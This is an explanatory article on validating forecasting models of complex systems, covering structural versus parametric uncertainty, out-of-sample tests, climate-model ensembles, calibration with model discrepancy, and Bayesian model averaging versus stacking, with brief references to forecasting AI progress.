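# Validating forecasts of complex systems when the model itself may be wrong: ensembles, out-of-sample tests and forecasts of AI progress

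## Wrong numbers, wrong equations and what a test can show

Validating a forecasting model means finding out how far it can be trusted before anyone acts on its forecasts. A model here is anything that turns present knowledge into a statement about a later date, such as a set of equations, a curve fitted to past data or a computer simulation. Weather services, epidemiologists and economists rely on such models, and researchers now also build them to forecast the progress of artificial intelligence. A forecast can fail because a number in the model was wrong or because the equations were wrong. A model with wrong equations may still have matched the past closely, so its failure tends to come as a surprise.

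*Climate nonlinearities* (Cael, Britten and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes parametric uncertainty, which is not knowing what numbers, or parameters, to plug into the equations, from structural uncertainty, which is not knowing what equations to use. Modellers often ignore structural uncertainty because it is harder to characterise.

### What makes a system complex

An engineer can learn how a beam bends by loading a hundred beams, but nobody can rerun the climate or the world economy. Feedback also makes such systems hard to forecast. The glossary of the sixth assessment report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, describes a climate feedback as an interaction in which a change in one quantity alters a second, which then changes the first again. Positive feedback enlarges the original change and negative feedback weakens it, so a small mistake about the strength of a feedback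 can grow with each pass round the loop. AI systems that speed up AI research would create a positive feedback.

Averages are unreliable guides when a system has thresholds, levels past which it behaves differently. In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) examined 49 runs of one climate model that differed only in their starting conditions. Eight-year average winter precipitation over the Mediterranean basin varied by about 17% across the runs. If a region's climate shifts to a new state at some point within that range, the mean of the 49 runs is of little use to a planner.

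The parts of a complex system also affect one another across scales. Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, recount that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that a tiny change in the starting values of even a simple set of nonlinear equations could alter the later solution. In 1969 he found that errors at the scale of a cumulus cloud can spread to whole weather systems in two days and to the largest motions of the atmosphere in two weeks.

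Forecasters also have only one observed history to learn from. Slingo and Palmer present 2,000 years of El Niño, the irregular warming of the eastern tropical Pacific, simulated by a climate model. Although the model holds sunlight and greenhouse gases constant, El Niño activity is strong in some centuries and weak in others. One stretch of several decades closely resembles the real record. A forecaster with only the real record cannot tell whether that record is typical.

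### Four sources of error

When a forecast of a complex system is wrong, the error may come from the starting state, the parameter values, the structure of the model or conditions outside the model.

Nobody measures the starting state exactly, but the effect on a forecast depends on which quantities are uncertain. Stainforth and colleagues compare uncertainty about small, rapidly mixing motions to the roll of a die, because better measurement would not narrow a forecast of the climate decades ahead. The forecaster can only work out the odds. Better information about slow quantities, such as the pattern of temperature and salinity in the oceans, would improve the forecast.

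A model's parameter values are the numbers its equations need, such as the growth rate in a fitted trend. Its structure is the choice of equations, variables and causal links. The complex climate models that Stainforth and colleagues discussed in 2007 left out the carbon cycle and much atmospheric chemistry, so no parameter values could have made them reproduce every relevant aspect of the climate.

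Outside conditions drive the system but are not part of the model. Examples are greenhouse gas emissions for a climate model and investment in computing for many models of AI progress. Stainforth and colleagues compare uncertainty about these conditions to a swimmer's choice of where to swim. Drowning is unlikely in a children's pool and more likely off a beach with a strong undertow. A forecaster does not have to remove this uncertainty, as long as they can give reliable information about each choice.

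The relative importance of the four sources of uncertainty changes as forecasts extend further ahead. According to Slingo and Palmer, the present state of the ocean has little influence on climate projections beyond a decade or so. After that, the formulation of the models is the major source of uncertainty, apart from emissions. Better observations of today's ocean would therefore do little to improve a projection for the 2080s.

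### Forecasts, projections and hindcasts

Climate scientists distinguish forecasts from conditional projections because people partly choose the outside conditions, such as emissions. A forecast, or prediction, starts from a particular state of the system and estimates what will happen. A conditional projection estimates the response to an assumed scenario, whose assumptions, the IPCC notes, may never come true. If emissions turn out to be low, that does not refute a projection that assumed high emissions. Testing the model behind that projection requires rerunning the model with the emissions that occurred.

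A hindcast, or backtest, is a forecast of a past period made as if from an earlier date, so it can be checked against outcomes already on record. Slingo and Palmer consider large sets of hindcasts essential in seasonal forecasting, where forecasters use them to estimate and correct a model's bias. In making this correction, however, forecasters assume that the climate has stayed the same. For the winter of 2009–10, the British seasonal forecast gave a 20% chance of a cold winter when adjusted against the previous 40 years. Adjusting it against only the previous ten would have raised the figure to more than 40%.

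A comparison with past data tests a model only if the data were not used to build, fit or choose it. Such a comparison is called an out-of-sample test, while agreement with data that were used is called in-sample fit. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* says that modellers usually hold back about 20% of the data for testing, and recommends a test period at least as long as the furthest forecast the user needs.

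Weather forecasters can meet that standard because new observations arrive every day, but forecasters of the climate at the end of the century cannot. Stainforth and colleagues point out that records of past climate guided the development of the models and are therefore in-sample, and that a climate model goes out of use long before the date it forecasts. Failure to reproduce the past still exposes a defect in a model, but success gives much weaker support because the modellers already had those records when they developed it.

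### Two curves that agree and then part

A small calculation shows how far a wrong equation can travel before anyone notices. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows exponentially, so that its value at time t is e^t, where e is about 2.718. Take another with the same start and the same underlying growth rate, but with a ceiling of 1,000 that slows its growth as it rises. This one follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

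exponential: x(t) = e^t

logistic: x(t) = 1,000 × e^t / (999 + e^t)

Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives 1 + (e^t − 1)/1,000, so the relative gap between them is negligible while e^t is much smaller than the ceiling.

| t | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential ÷ logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 1.15 |
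| 7 | 1,097 | 523 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 957 | 23.0 |

Suppose the logistic curve is the true one. A forecaster who does not know this draws an exponential through the values at t = 0 and t = 2, and keeps the value at t = 3 for a test. The fitted growth rate is 0.997, and the forecast for t = 3 is 19.9. The true value is 19.7, so the exponential passes an out-of-sample test with an error of less than 1%. At t = 10, the same exponential gives about 21,300, some 22 times the true value of 957.

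Adding an error bar does not fix the forecast. If the reading at t = 2 could be off by 2% either way, the forecast for t = 10 ranges from about 19,300 to 23,600, but that range covers only parametric uncertainty. It leaves out the ceiling because the equation has none. Closer study of the early data would not settle the matter either. With errors of 2% in the readings, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 fits just as well up to t = 3 and reaches about 6,900 at t = 10. The test was a sound check of the equation one step ahead, but the forecast extended eight steps ahead. Later data would help, as would knowledge from elsewhere about what might limit growth. Rival curves fitted to a few years of data on AI systems present the same difficulty.

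Cael and colleagues wrote six versions of a one-line energy-balance equation that economists use in models of climate damage. In one, the strength of the climate feedback changes with temperature; in another, a slow feedback builds up over decades. They treated all six as equally plausible at first, then weighted them by how well they matched recorded temperatures from 1850 to 2020. The version with the temperature-dependent feedback was the most probable, at 45%, and the other five shared the remaining 55%. In projections for 2100 under one standard emissions scenario, the middle half of the results from all six versions spanned a range three times as wide as the middle half from the leading version alone.

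The version of the equation that best fits the past is suspect, because its feedback changes with temperature in the opposite direction to the one larger climate models suggest. Cael and colleagues think this is probably because recent warming has been concentrated in tropical regions where it is unusually effective at offsetting the extra heating. They do not expect that pattern to last, so this version may fit best for a temporary reason and may underestimate future warming.

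### Why Oreskes and colleagues said no model can be verified

In the early 1990s, American agencies were using computer models of groundwater to judge whether a proposed store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe. Official documents described models as "validated", and the Department of Energy defined validation as establishing that a model reflects the behaviour of the real world. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can establish this.

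To verify a model, in the strict sense, is to demonstrate that it is true. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in logic, where nothing from outside can interfere. A model of an aquifer is open in several ways. Its inputs, such as how easily water passes through the rock, are incompletely known. Geologists often measure those inputs on a much smaller scale than the model's cells, which may be metres or kilometres across. The data also depend on assumptions about instruments and about processes that nobody has observed directly.

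When such a model's output disagrees with observation, something is wrong, but the modeller may not be able to tell whether the main idea or one of these supporting assumptions is at fault. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors within one model can cancel each other out undetected. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction was correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and work if it rains. Finding that person at home does not prove that it is raining.

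Oreskes and colleagues were equally critical of a common practice among hydrologists, who would tune a model on one part of the data and "verify" it on the rest. The model usually fitted the second part badly, so the modellers adjusted it further until it fitted, which turned the second part into more tuning data. A review they cite supports their concern. It covered five studies that checked groundwater models after the forecast period had passed, and none of the models had predicted the future accurately. The typical causes were a wrong conception of the system and changes in the system that the modellers had not anticipated.

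On this view, a model can still be confirmed, but never completely. Each correct prediction gives it some support, and a larger and more varied set of correct predictions gives it more. Not all modellers accepted this. Rykiel (1996), writing about ecology, found some authors who considered validation essential, others who considered it impossible, and others who thought a test could only show a model to be invalid.

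Oreskes and colleagues concede that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis, so the impossibility of verification gives no reason to trust an aquifer model less than the laws of motion. They also observe that different models can produce the same output, that errors can cancel out, and that systems change. These problems are more damaging because they are severe for some models and slight for others, so a user can ask how severe they are for a particular model.

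### Adequate for what?

The practical reply to Oreskes and colleagues begins by giving up on testing whether models are true, since modellers simplify on purpose and know from the start that their models are false in some respects. The philosopher Wendy Parker has therefore argued that evaluators should test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose. In a weak sense, a model is adequate if using it on one occasion achieves the purpose, which can happen by luck. In the sense that matters to most users, a model is adequate if it is very likely to achieve the purpose when used by specified people, with a specified method, in a specified range of circumstances.

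Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a model to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level at particular places within 48 hours. An evaluator can directly test the claim that the model predicts this accurately, by counting how many forecasts in a sample were right. The result is stronger if the sample is large and includes the hard cases. Errors that cancel each other out weaken this claim less than they weaken the claim that the model is true, as long as they keep cancelling in the conditions in which forecasters will use the model.

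The exponential in the worked example could forecast one step ahead to within 2% but was useless for forecasting eight steps ahead, so it cannot be called simply "valid" or "invalid". Similarly, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) recounts that climate scientists gave some models in CMIP6, a large international comparison project, less weight or none in estimates of future warming, but not in estimates of some other variables. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, concluded from business and economic forecasting that a method should be evaluated in the situations where people will use it and against reasonable alternatives.

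In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists obstacles to the approach, including scarce observations, opaque models and the problem of judging parts of a model separately when they work only in combination. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbe research to argue that the standard can fail when the people who generate data are not the people who use them.

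For forecasts decades ahead, no sample of comparable uses exists. An evaluator must then argue from other evidence, such as how the modellers built the model or how well it did on easier problems, and must say how those problems differ from the one of interest. If that argument is too weak, the modeller can make a weaker claim. For example, the evidence may not show that a climate model is adequate for forecasting regional rainfall within a stated margin, but it may still show that the model is adequate for identifying outcomes a planner should not rule out.

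## Carrying uncertainty in the parameters through to the forecast

A forecaster who accepts a model's equations usually still knows its parameter values only roughly. The standard approach is to run the model many times with different plausible values and report all the results.

Suppose a quantity doubles at a steady rate and its doubling time, T, lies between 4 and 7 months. Over 24 months it grows by a factor of 2^(24/T). A doubling time of 4 months gives six doublings, or 64-fold growth, while 7 months gives about 3.4 doublings, or 11-fold growth. A less than twofold range in the doubling time therefore produces an about sixfold range in the forecast.

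To estimate which results between these two figures are likely, the forecaster needs a probability distribution for T, called a prior. The simplest choice treats every doubling time between 4 and 7 months as equally likely. In a procedure called Monte Carlo propagation, the forecaster then draws several thousand values of T at random, calculates the growth for each and sorts the results. Half of them fall below 21-fold growth, and the middle 90% run from about 11-fold to 55-fold. Even in this simple case, the choice of prior affects the answer. Treating every growth rate in the corresponding range as equally likely, instead of every doubling time, raises the median from 21-fold to 26-fold.

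Data then change the probabilities, according to Bayes' theorem:

p(T | y) = p(y | T) × p(T) / p(y)

Here y is the data and p(T) is the prior. The likelihood, p(y | T), is the probability of seeing those data if T were the true value, and p(y) is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The result, p(T | y), is the posterior. Suppose a measurement shows that the quantity grew fivefold over the past 12 months, with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The table allows only four doubling times to keep the arithmetic short.

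| Doubling time (months) | Prior | Growth implied over 12 months | Posterior | Forecast growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 8.0 | 0.6% | 64 |
| 5 | 25% | 5.3 | 53.2% | 27.9 |
| 6 | 25% | 4.0 | 33.5% | 16.0 |
| 7 | 25% | 3.3 | 12.6% | 10.8 |

The measurement all but eliminates the 4-month doubling time, and the mean forecast falls from 30-fold to 22-fold growth.

A real model has too many combinations of parameter values to list in a table. Forecasters therefore draw samples from the posterior, run the model once for each draw and read the percentiles of the forecast from the results. They have to draw the parameters jointly, because a high value of one parameter often fits the data only if another is low, and drawing each one separately would include combinations that the data rule out.

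If the model is slow, even this takes too much computing time. Shin, Kale and Howland (2026), in *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*, studied the turbulence parameters of a widely used weather model, a task that would normally take on the order of 100,000 runs. They ran the model a few hundred times and trained an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, on the results. The emulator then replaced the model for the remaining runs. An emulator has its own errors, which tend to be larger for parameter values far from those the modellers ran.

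### Two experiments on one climate model

In climate modelling, a perturbed-parameter ensemble is a set of runs that differ in their parameter values. Two early ensembles used the same British atmosphere model to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide.

In 2004 a team at the Met Office's Hadley Centre varied 29 of the model's roughly 100 parameters, using low, middle and high values that experts considered plausible. The team changed one parameter at a time, which gave 53 versions of the model. It then estimated the climate sensitivity of four million random combinations of changes by assuming that the separate effects add up. With all combinations weighted equally, the 5–95% range was 1.9 to 5.3 °C. Weighting them by how well they reproduced the present climate changed the range to 2.4 to 5.4 °C and raised the median from 2.9 to 3.5 °C. The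 team regarded the spread of its predictions as a lower limit, because every version shared the same basic structure.

A year later, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels*, changed several parameters at once. They chose six that affect clouds and rain, and ran the model on volunteers' idle home computers through climateprediction.net. They started with 2,578 simulations, removed unstable runs and averaged those that differed only in their starting conditions, which left 414 versions of the model. They set aside six of these because of a known fault in the simplified ocean. Among the rest, climate sensitivity ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most values lay near 3.4 °C, the figure for the standard version, but 4.2% were above 8 °C.

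These results also undermined the assumption that the effects of separate changes add up. Adding the individual effects systematically underestimated the sensitivity of versions with several changes, and more than a fifth of the estimates were off by over two standard errors.

The 4.2% is a share of model versions, not a probability that the real sensitivity exceeds 8 °C. Stainforth and colleagues describe the parameter values they tried as relatively arbitrary, and the shape of the distribution depended on them. When they left out all changes to the entrainment coefficient, which governs how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, no version exceeded 8 °C. They declined to publish a probability distribution because of this dependence and because observations did little to narrow the range.

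Even with more computing power, researchers can still test only a small fraction of the possible parameter combinations. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (Yang, Semie and colleagues, 2026) used 100 runs of an atmosphere model in which 34 parameters varied. Trying just two values of each parameter in every combination would take about 17 billion runs.

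### Finding the parameters that matter

Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of a forecast among the parameters that cause it. It does so with two quantities named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a forecast Y and a parameter X_i that varies independently of the others, the first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index for X_i, the analyst holds X_i at one value, averages Y over all the other parameters, and repeats this for other values of X_i. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of Y. Learning the true value of X_i would reduce the variance of Y by this share, on average.

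The total index also counts interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another:

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

This time the analyst fixes X_~i, meaning every parameter except X_i, and measures how much variance remains. The difference between the two indices is the share of variance due to interactions.

Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, work through the function Y = 3X₁² + X₂X₃ − 2X₄, where each input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. X₁ accounts for 68% of the variance and X₄ for 28%, and neither interacts with anything, so their two indices are equal. For X₂ and X₃ the first-order index is 0.018 and the total index is 0.024, because the effect of each depends on the other. (The table of exact values that Mohammadi and colleagues print has 0 and 0.041 for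 these two inputs. That is a slip, and their own simulated estimates agree with the figures given here.)

A parameter with a high first-order index is worth measuring better, and the modeller can safely fix any parameter whose total index is near zero. Estimating both indices for d parameters takes N × (d + 2) runs, where N is the number of random samples. This came to 30,000 runs for this small function.

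The indices depend on the ranges the analyst assumed for the parameters. A parameter with a large effect gets a low index if its assumed range is narrow, even if the true uncertainty is wider. A process that the equations leave out has no index.

### Discarding values that cannot match the data

History matching uses observations more cautiously than Bayes' theorem does. It discards parameter values that are very unlikely to reproduce the observations and keeps everything else, without ranking what remains. Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues (2022), in *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package*, define the implausibility I of a set of parameter values x by

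I²(x) = (E[f(x)] − z)² / (V_emulator + V_observation + V_discrepancy)

The numerator is the squared distance between the emulator's prediction, E[f(x)], and the observation, z. The denominator adds the variances that could explain this distance: the emulator's error, the measurement error and an allowance for model discrepancy, which is the mismatch that would remain even at the best parameter values. Analysts commonly discard x if I is greater than 3, because at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

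In the doubling-time example, a 4-month doubling time implies eightfold growth over 12 months, but measured growth was fivefold, with a standard deviation of 1. No emulator is needed, so with no allowance for model discrepancy, I equals 3, which is the cut-off. If the forecaster gives model discrepancy the same standard deviation as the measurement, I falls to 2.1, well below the cut-off, and the 4-month doubling time is not ruled out.

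Analysts narrow the range of parameters in rounds, called waves. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010) explains that an emulator accurate over the whole range would need too many runs of the model. Accuracy is also unnecessary where the output is obviously wrong. Analysts therefore begin with a rough emulator, discard the worst regions, run the model again in what is left and build a better emulator there. They repeat this until the emulator's variance is smaller than the other two variances. They call the remaining region "not yet ruled out" because a value in it may fit well, or the emulator may be too uncertain there to exclude it.

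History matching can rule out every parameter value tried, whereas Bayesian posterior probabilities always add up to one, so some values receive a high probability even if all of them fit badly. Ruling out every value suggests that the equations are wrong, although Yang and colleagues point out that the sample may instead have missed a small acceptable region. If the data restrict each of five parameters to 5% of its range, the acceptable region is about three ten-millionths of the original parameter space, and a million random draws would probably miss it.

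They also disagree with the usual practice of widening the tolerance until some parameter values pass. In their controlled experiments, this pulled the estimates towards values that compensated for the structural error. Their method drops the observations that no parameter values can match and calibrates the model on the rest. This protects the parameter estimates from that bias, but the model is still wrong about the dropped observations.

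### Different parameters, same fit

Sometimes very different parameter values fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable, and environmental modellers call this equifinality. Suppose a quantity has doubled twice a year because of growing investment and better methods. If both have contributed steadily, we can infer only that their contributions add up to two doublings a year. Investment might supply 1.5 of them, or only 0.5. If both causes continue at the same pace, every split gives the same forecast of 16-fold growth over the next two years. If investment stops growing, the first split gives twofold growth and the second gives eightfold. A longer record of the same kind would not help us tell the splits apart, but we could do so with data from a period when investment's growth rate changed and methods kept improving at the same rate.

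The climateprediction.net ensemble had the same problem. Stainforth and colleagues compared each version of the model with observed temperature, air pressure, rainfall and two flows of heat between sea and air. Every version's overall error was within or below the range of other leading climate models, so the comparison could not rule out either the lowest or the highest climate sensitivities.

Other evidence could count against the very high sensitivities. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, responded to the result with an estimate from the last ice age, when both the temperature change and its causes are roughly known. It put the sensitivity at about 3 °C, give or take 1 °C. Later, *The feedback causing the high climate sensitivity* traced the very high sensitivity of a model version with low entrainment to water vapour in the stratosphere. In that version, the amount of stratospheric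 vapour differed markedly from observations and rose further as the climate warmed. The 2005 comparison did not include stratospheric vapour among its five quantities.

Modellers can check in advance whether their data can separate the parameters by running a perfect-model experiment, which *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) lists among the ways to address equifinality. They generate artificial observations from the model with known parameter values, then try to recover those values. If they can't, they won't be able to with real data of the same kind either. Success shows that the method works when the equations are exactly right.

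### More data, narrower interval, same mistake

With real data the equations are never exactly right, and calculating the posterior does not correct for this unless the forecaster adds a correction. The exponential and logistic curves of the previous section illustrate the danger. The true curve is the logistic, which levels off at 1,000, but the forecaster assumes an exponential that starts at 1 and estimates its growth rate from readings at t = 3, each with an independent error of 2%.

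| Number of readings at t = 3 | 95% interval for the forecast at t = 10 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,100 to 23,600 | 957 |
| 100 | 20,400 to 21,000 | 957 |

With a hundred readings, the interval is about ten times narrower, but its centre is still more than 20 times too high. The interval correctly reflects uncertainty about the growth rate of an exponential, but the quantity does not follow an exponential.

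Readings at another time would be more useful than more readings at the same time. At t = 2 the fitted exponential is about 0.6% too low, and the average of a hundred readings there would have an error of only 0.2%, so comparing the two would probably reveal the misfit. The forecaster has to make that comparison because the width of the interval does not reflect the misfit.

The same condition applies to estimates of how quickly future data will settle a question. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) estimates how fast new observations will narrow the range of climate sensitivity. It generates artificial observations with a simple model, then fits the same model to them. If the real climate behaves differently from that model, the range could narrow as fast as estimated but around the wrong value.

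The share of uncertainty that such intervals leave out can also grow with the length of the forecast. In the projections by Cael and colleagues, the spread across all six versions of the climate equation was three times the spread of the best-fitting version alone in 2100, and 3.7 times in 2300 under the same emissions scenario.

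## Representing error in the model's structure

The intervals in the previous section were too narrow because they allowed for error in the parameters but not in the equations. To account for error in the equations, a forecaster can add a term to one model for its errors, or use several models and divide the weight among them. Both approaches require some knowledge of how the models fail, which is scarcest for conditions nobody has observed yet.

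### A term for what the equations leave out

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the extra term in 2001. O’Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes their equation as

z_i = η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i

Here z_i is an observation made under conditions x_i, η(x_i, θ) is the model's output under those conditions with the best parameter values θ, and ε_i is measurement noise. The new term, δ(x_i), is the model discrepancy. History matching allows for it with a single variance, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate it as a function of the conditions. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) recounts their view that this function cannot be zero everywhere, because every computer model simplifies reality.

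Because nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over curves whose values tend to be similar at neighbouring points and almost unrelated at distant ones. They centred the prior on zero, so before seeing any data the forecaster considers the model as likely to be too high as too low.

How much the discrepancy matters depends on the parameter. Modellers adjust tuning parameters only to improve the fit, so a "wrong" value does no harm if the forecasts are good. Physical parameters, such as a machine's efficiency, have a meaning outside the model, and a wrong value will mislead anyone who uses it in another calculation.

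Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem with an invented machine that turns effort, x, into work, y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, it produces 2.17 units of work, compared with 2.6 for a frictionless machine.

O'Hagan first fits the model with no discrepancy term, which amounts to drawing a straight line from the origin through noisy readings. The table gives his estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

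| Number of readings | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

The estimate depends on where the readings came from. As with the exponential, extra readings only narrow the range around a wrong value. With 91 readings between 0.1 and 4, the true efficiency is more than six standard deviations from the estimate.

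O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its true initial heating rate is 10, and its temperature peaks at 12.17, at time 2.24. Fitted to 91 readings taken before time 1, the model gives a peak of 19.42. Fitted to 91 readings between times 0.4 and 4, it gives a much closer peak of 11.85. But the estimated heating rate gets worse, rising from 10.57 to 12.77. The second set of readings covers the peak, and fitting the model to that peak distorts the heating rate, which is a physical parameter.

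Adding a vague discrepancy term, the Gaussian process centred on zero, makes the posterior for the machine's β much wider. The posterior no longer narrows around a wrong value as readings accumulate, though it still misses the true value, 0.65. Predictions inside the range of the data are good. With readings at efforts up to 4, the forecast of the machine's output at an effort of 1.5 is accurate and improves with more data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method more generally as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting the physical system.

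The parameter stays uncertain because the data measure only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. At an effort of 4, the model gives 2.6 with an efficiency of 0.65 and 2.0 with an efficiency of 0.5, so matching the observed 2.17 requires a discrepancy of −0.43 in the first case and +0.17 in the second. Any value of β can reproduce reality perfectly with a suitable curve δ, so the choice between values would depend on the prior even with unlimited readings.

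Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan therefore gave the discrepancy, δ, a prior that reflects how friction works. They required δ to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. They recovered the true efficiency only with realistic information of this kind.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes Plumlee's more automatic remedy from 2017, which makes the discrepancy orthogonal to the model's gradient with respect to its parameters, so that it cannot imitate the effect of changing a parameter. This gives a single answer, but real errors need not obey the rule. In the simple machine, for example, friction has an effect much like that of lower efficiency. For efforts spread evenly between 0.1 and 4, the rule defines the efficiency as 0.565, the same as the straight-line fit.

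Forecasts outside the range of the data remain weak. O'Hagan found that more readings at efforts below 4 did not improve the forecast at an effort of 6. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to zero, leaving only the fitted model's forecast. At an effort of 20, a line with a slope of 0.565 gives 11.3 units of work, but the real machine produces 6.5. Knowing the true efficiency of 0.65 would make this forecast worse, raising it to 13. The forecaster needs to know how friction grows at high effort, but the four conditions Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan imposed concern only efforts up to 1.5.

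A forecast of a later date is often an extrapolation of this sort. Past errors can show how the discrepancy behaved under past conditions, but if conditions are changing, forecasters need a reason to expect it to behave the same way.

### Averaging over a list of models

The statistician David Draper argued in 1995 that analysts usually search the data for the best-fitting structure, then proceed as if they had known it to be correct all along. The resulting forecasts tend to be overconfident. Draper's remedy was to keep several structures and average their forecasts, a procedure known as Bayesian model averaging:

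p(ỹ | y) = Σ_k p(ỹ | y, M_k) × p(M_k | y)

In this formula ỹ is the future value, y is the data and M_k is the k-th model on the list. Each model's forecast counts in proportion to p(M_k | y), the probability that the model is the true one given the data. That probability comes from Bayes' theorem:

p(M_k | y) ∝ p(y | M_k) × p(M_k)

The forecaster chooses the prior probability, p(M_k), and often gives every model the same value. The other factor, p(y | M_k), is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under model k, averaged over the prior for its parameters.

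The variance of the averaged forecast is the weighted average of the variances within the models plus the variance between the models' mean forecasts. A forecaster who picks a single model leaves out the second part, which may be the larger. In the growth example of the first section, an exponential and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 fitted the early data equally well but gave forecasts of about 21,300 and 6,900 for t = 10. With equal weights, the mean is 14,100 and the standard deviation between the two forecasts is 7,200. Uncertainty about the exponential's growth rate, with one reading at t = 3, contributed a standard deviation of only about 1,400.

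The wider forecast still misses the true value of 957, because neither of the curves being averaged comes near it. Averaging can account for uncertainty about the model's structure only among structures somebody has thought of.

The weights also depend on how wide the modeller makes each parameter's prior, a choice that may look harmless. Suppose two models have equal weight, and the modeller then makes the flat prior on one parameter of the first model ten times as wide, adding only values that fit the data badly. The first model's forecasts hardly change, but its marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior, falls about tenfold, so its weight drops from 50% to about 9%.

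### When every candidate is wrong

A list of models is closed if it includes the process that generated the data, and open otherwise. In the closed case, Bayesian model averaging normally shifts the weight to the true model as data accumulate. In the open case, it usually shifts the weight to a single model as well, but that model is only the least wrong one on the list.

The shift in weight can be abrupt. Suppose two wrong models start with equal weights, and the better one has an average log-likelihood advantage of 0.05 per observation, so it makes a typical observation about 5% more probable. After n observations, the odds in its favor are e^(0.05n) to 1.

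| Observations | Odds for the better model | Weight of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |
| 60 | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 200 | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% |

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the better model is any good. Odds of 22,000 to 1 are correct if one of the two models is true, but in the open case, by definition, neither is.

In a more extreme example, model A gives a price index a 90% chance of rising in any month, and model B gives it a 10% chance. Over 200 months the index rises 102 times and falls 98 times, much as a fair coin would. Each rise multiplies the odds for model A over model B by nine and each fall divides them by nine, so the final odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The averaged forecast for the next month is therefore a 90% chance of a rise. With 98 rises and 102 falls, it would have been 10%.

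### Choosing weights by prediction

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call Bayesian model averaging flawed in the open case and recommend stacking. Stacking drops the question of which model is true and looks for the blend of models that best predicts data they have not seen. With a logarithmic score, the forecaster chooses weights w_k, none of them negative and adding up to one, to maximise

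(1/n) × Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k × p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) )

Here y_−i means all the data except observation i. The forecaster leaves out each observation in turn, fits each model to the rest and records the probability each model gives to the omitted value. The forecaster then finds the weights under which the blended forecast would have scored best.

The models in the index example need no fitting, so only the last step remains. A blend with weight w on model A gives a rise a probability of 0.1 + 0.8w. The score is best when this probability equals the observed frequency of rises, 51%, so w is about 0.51. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes was 31% for model A alone and 50% for the blend. The blend is a sensible forecast even though both models are bad, because their errors are in opposite directions.

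A stacking weight is not the probability that a model is true. A mediocre model can receive a large weight if it forecasts well where the others fail, and a good model can receive none if another model makes nearly the same forecasts.

Statisticians had used stacking since the 1990s to combine single-number predictions. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions and to any proper scoring rule, a score that rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. To avoid refitting each model once for each observation left out, they used Pareto smoothed importance sampling, which reweights the results of a single fit to approximate a fit without a given observation. After comparing several methods on simulated and real data, they recommended stacking, with a faster approximation when computing time is short.

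*A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also reports work in which stacking was more robust than Bayesian model averaging, possibly because stacking chooses its weights by testing on held-out data. According to the paper, predictions in open settings might improve further if the weights do not have to add up to one.

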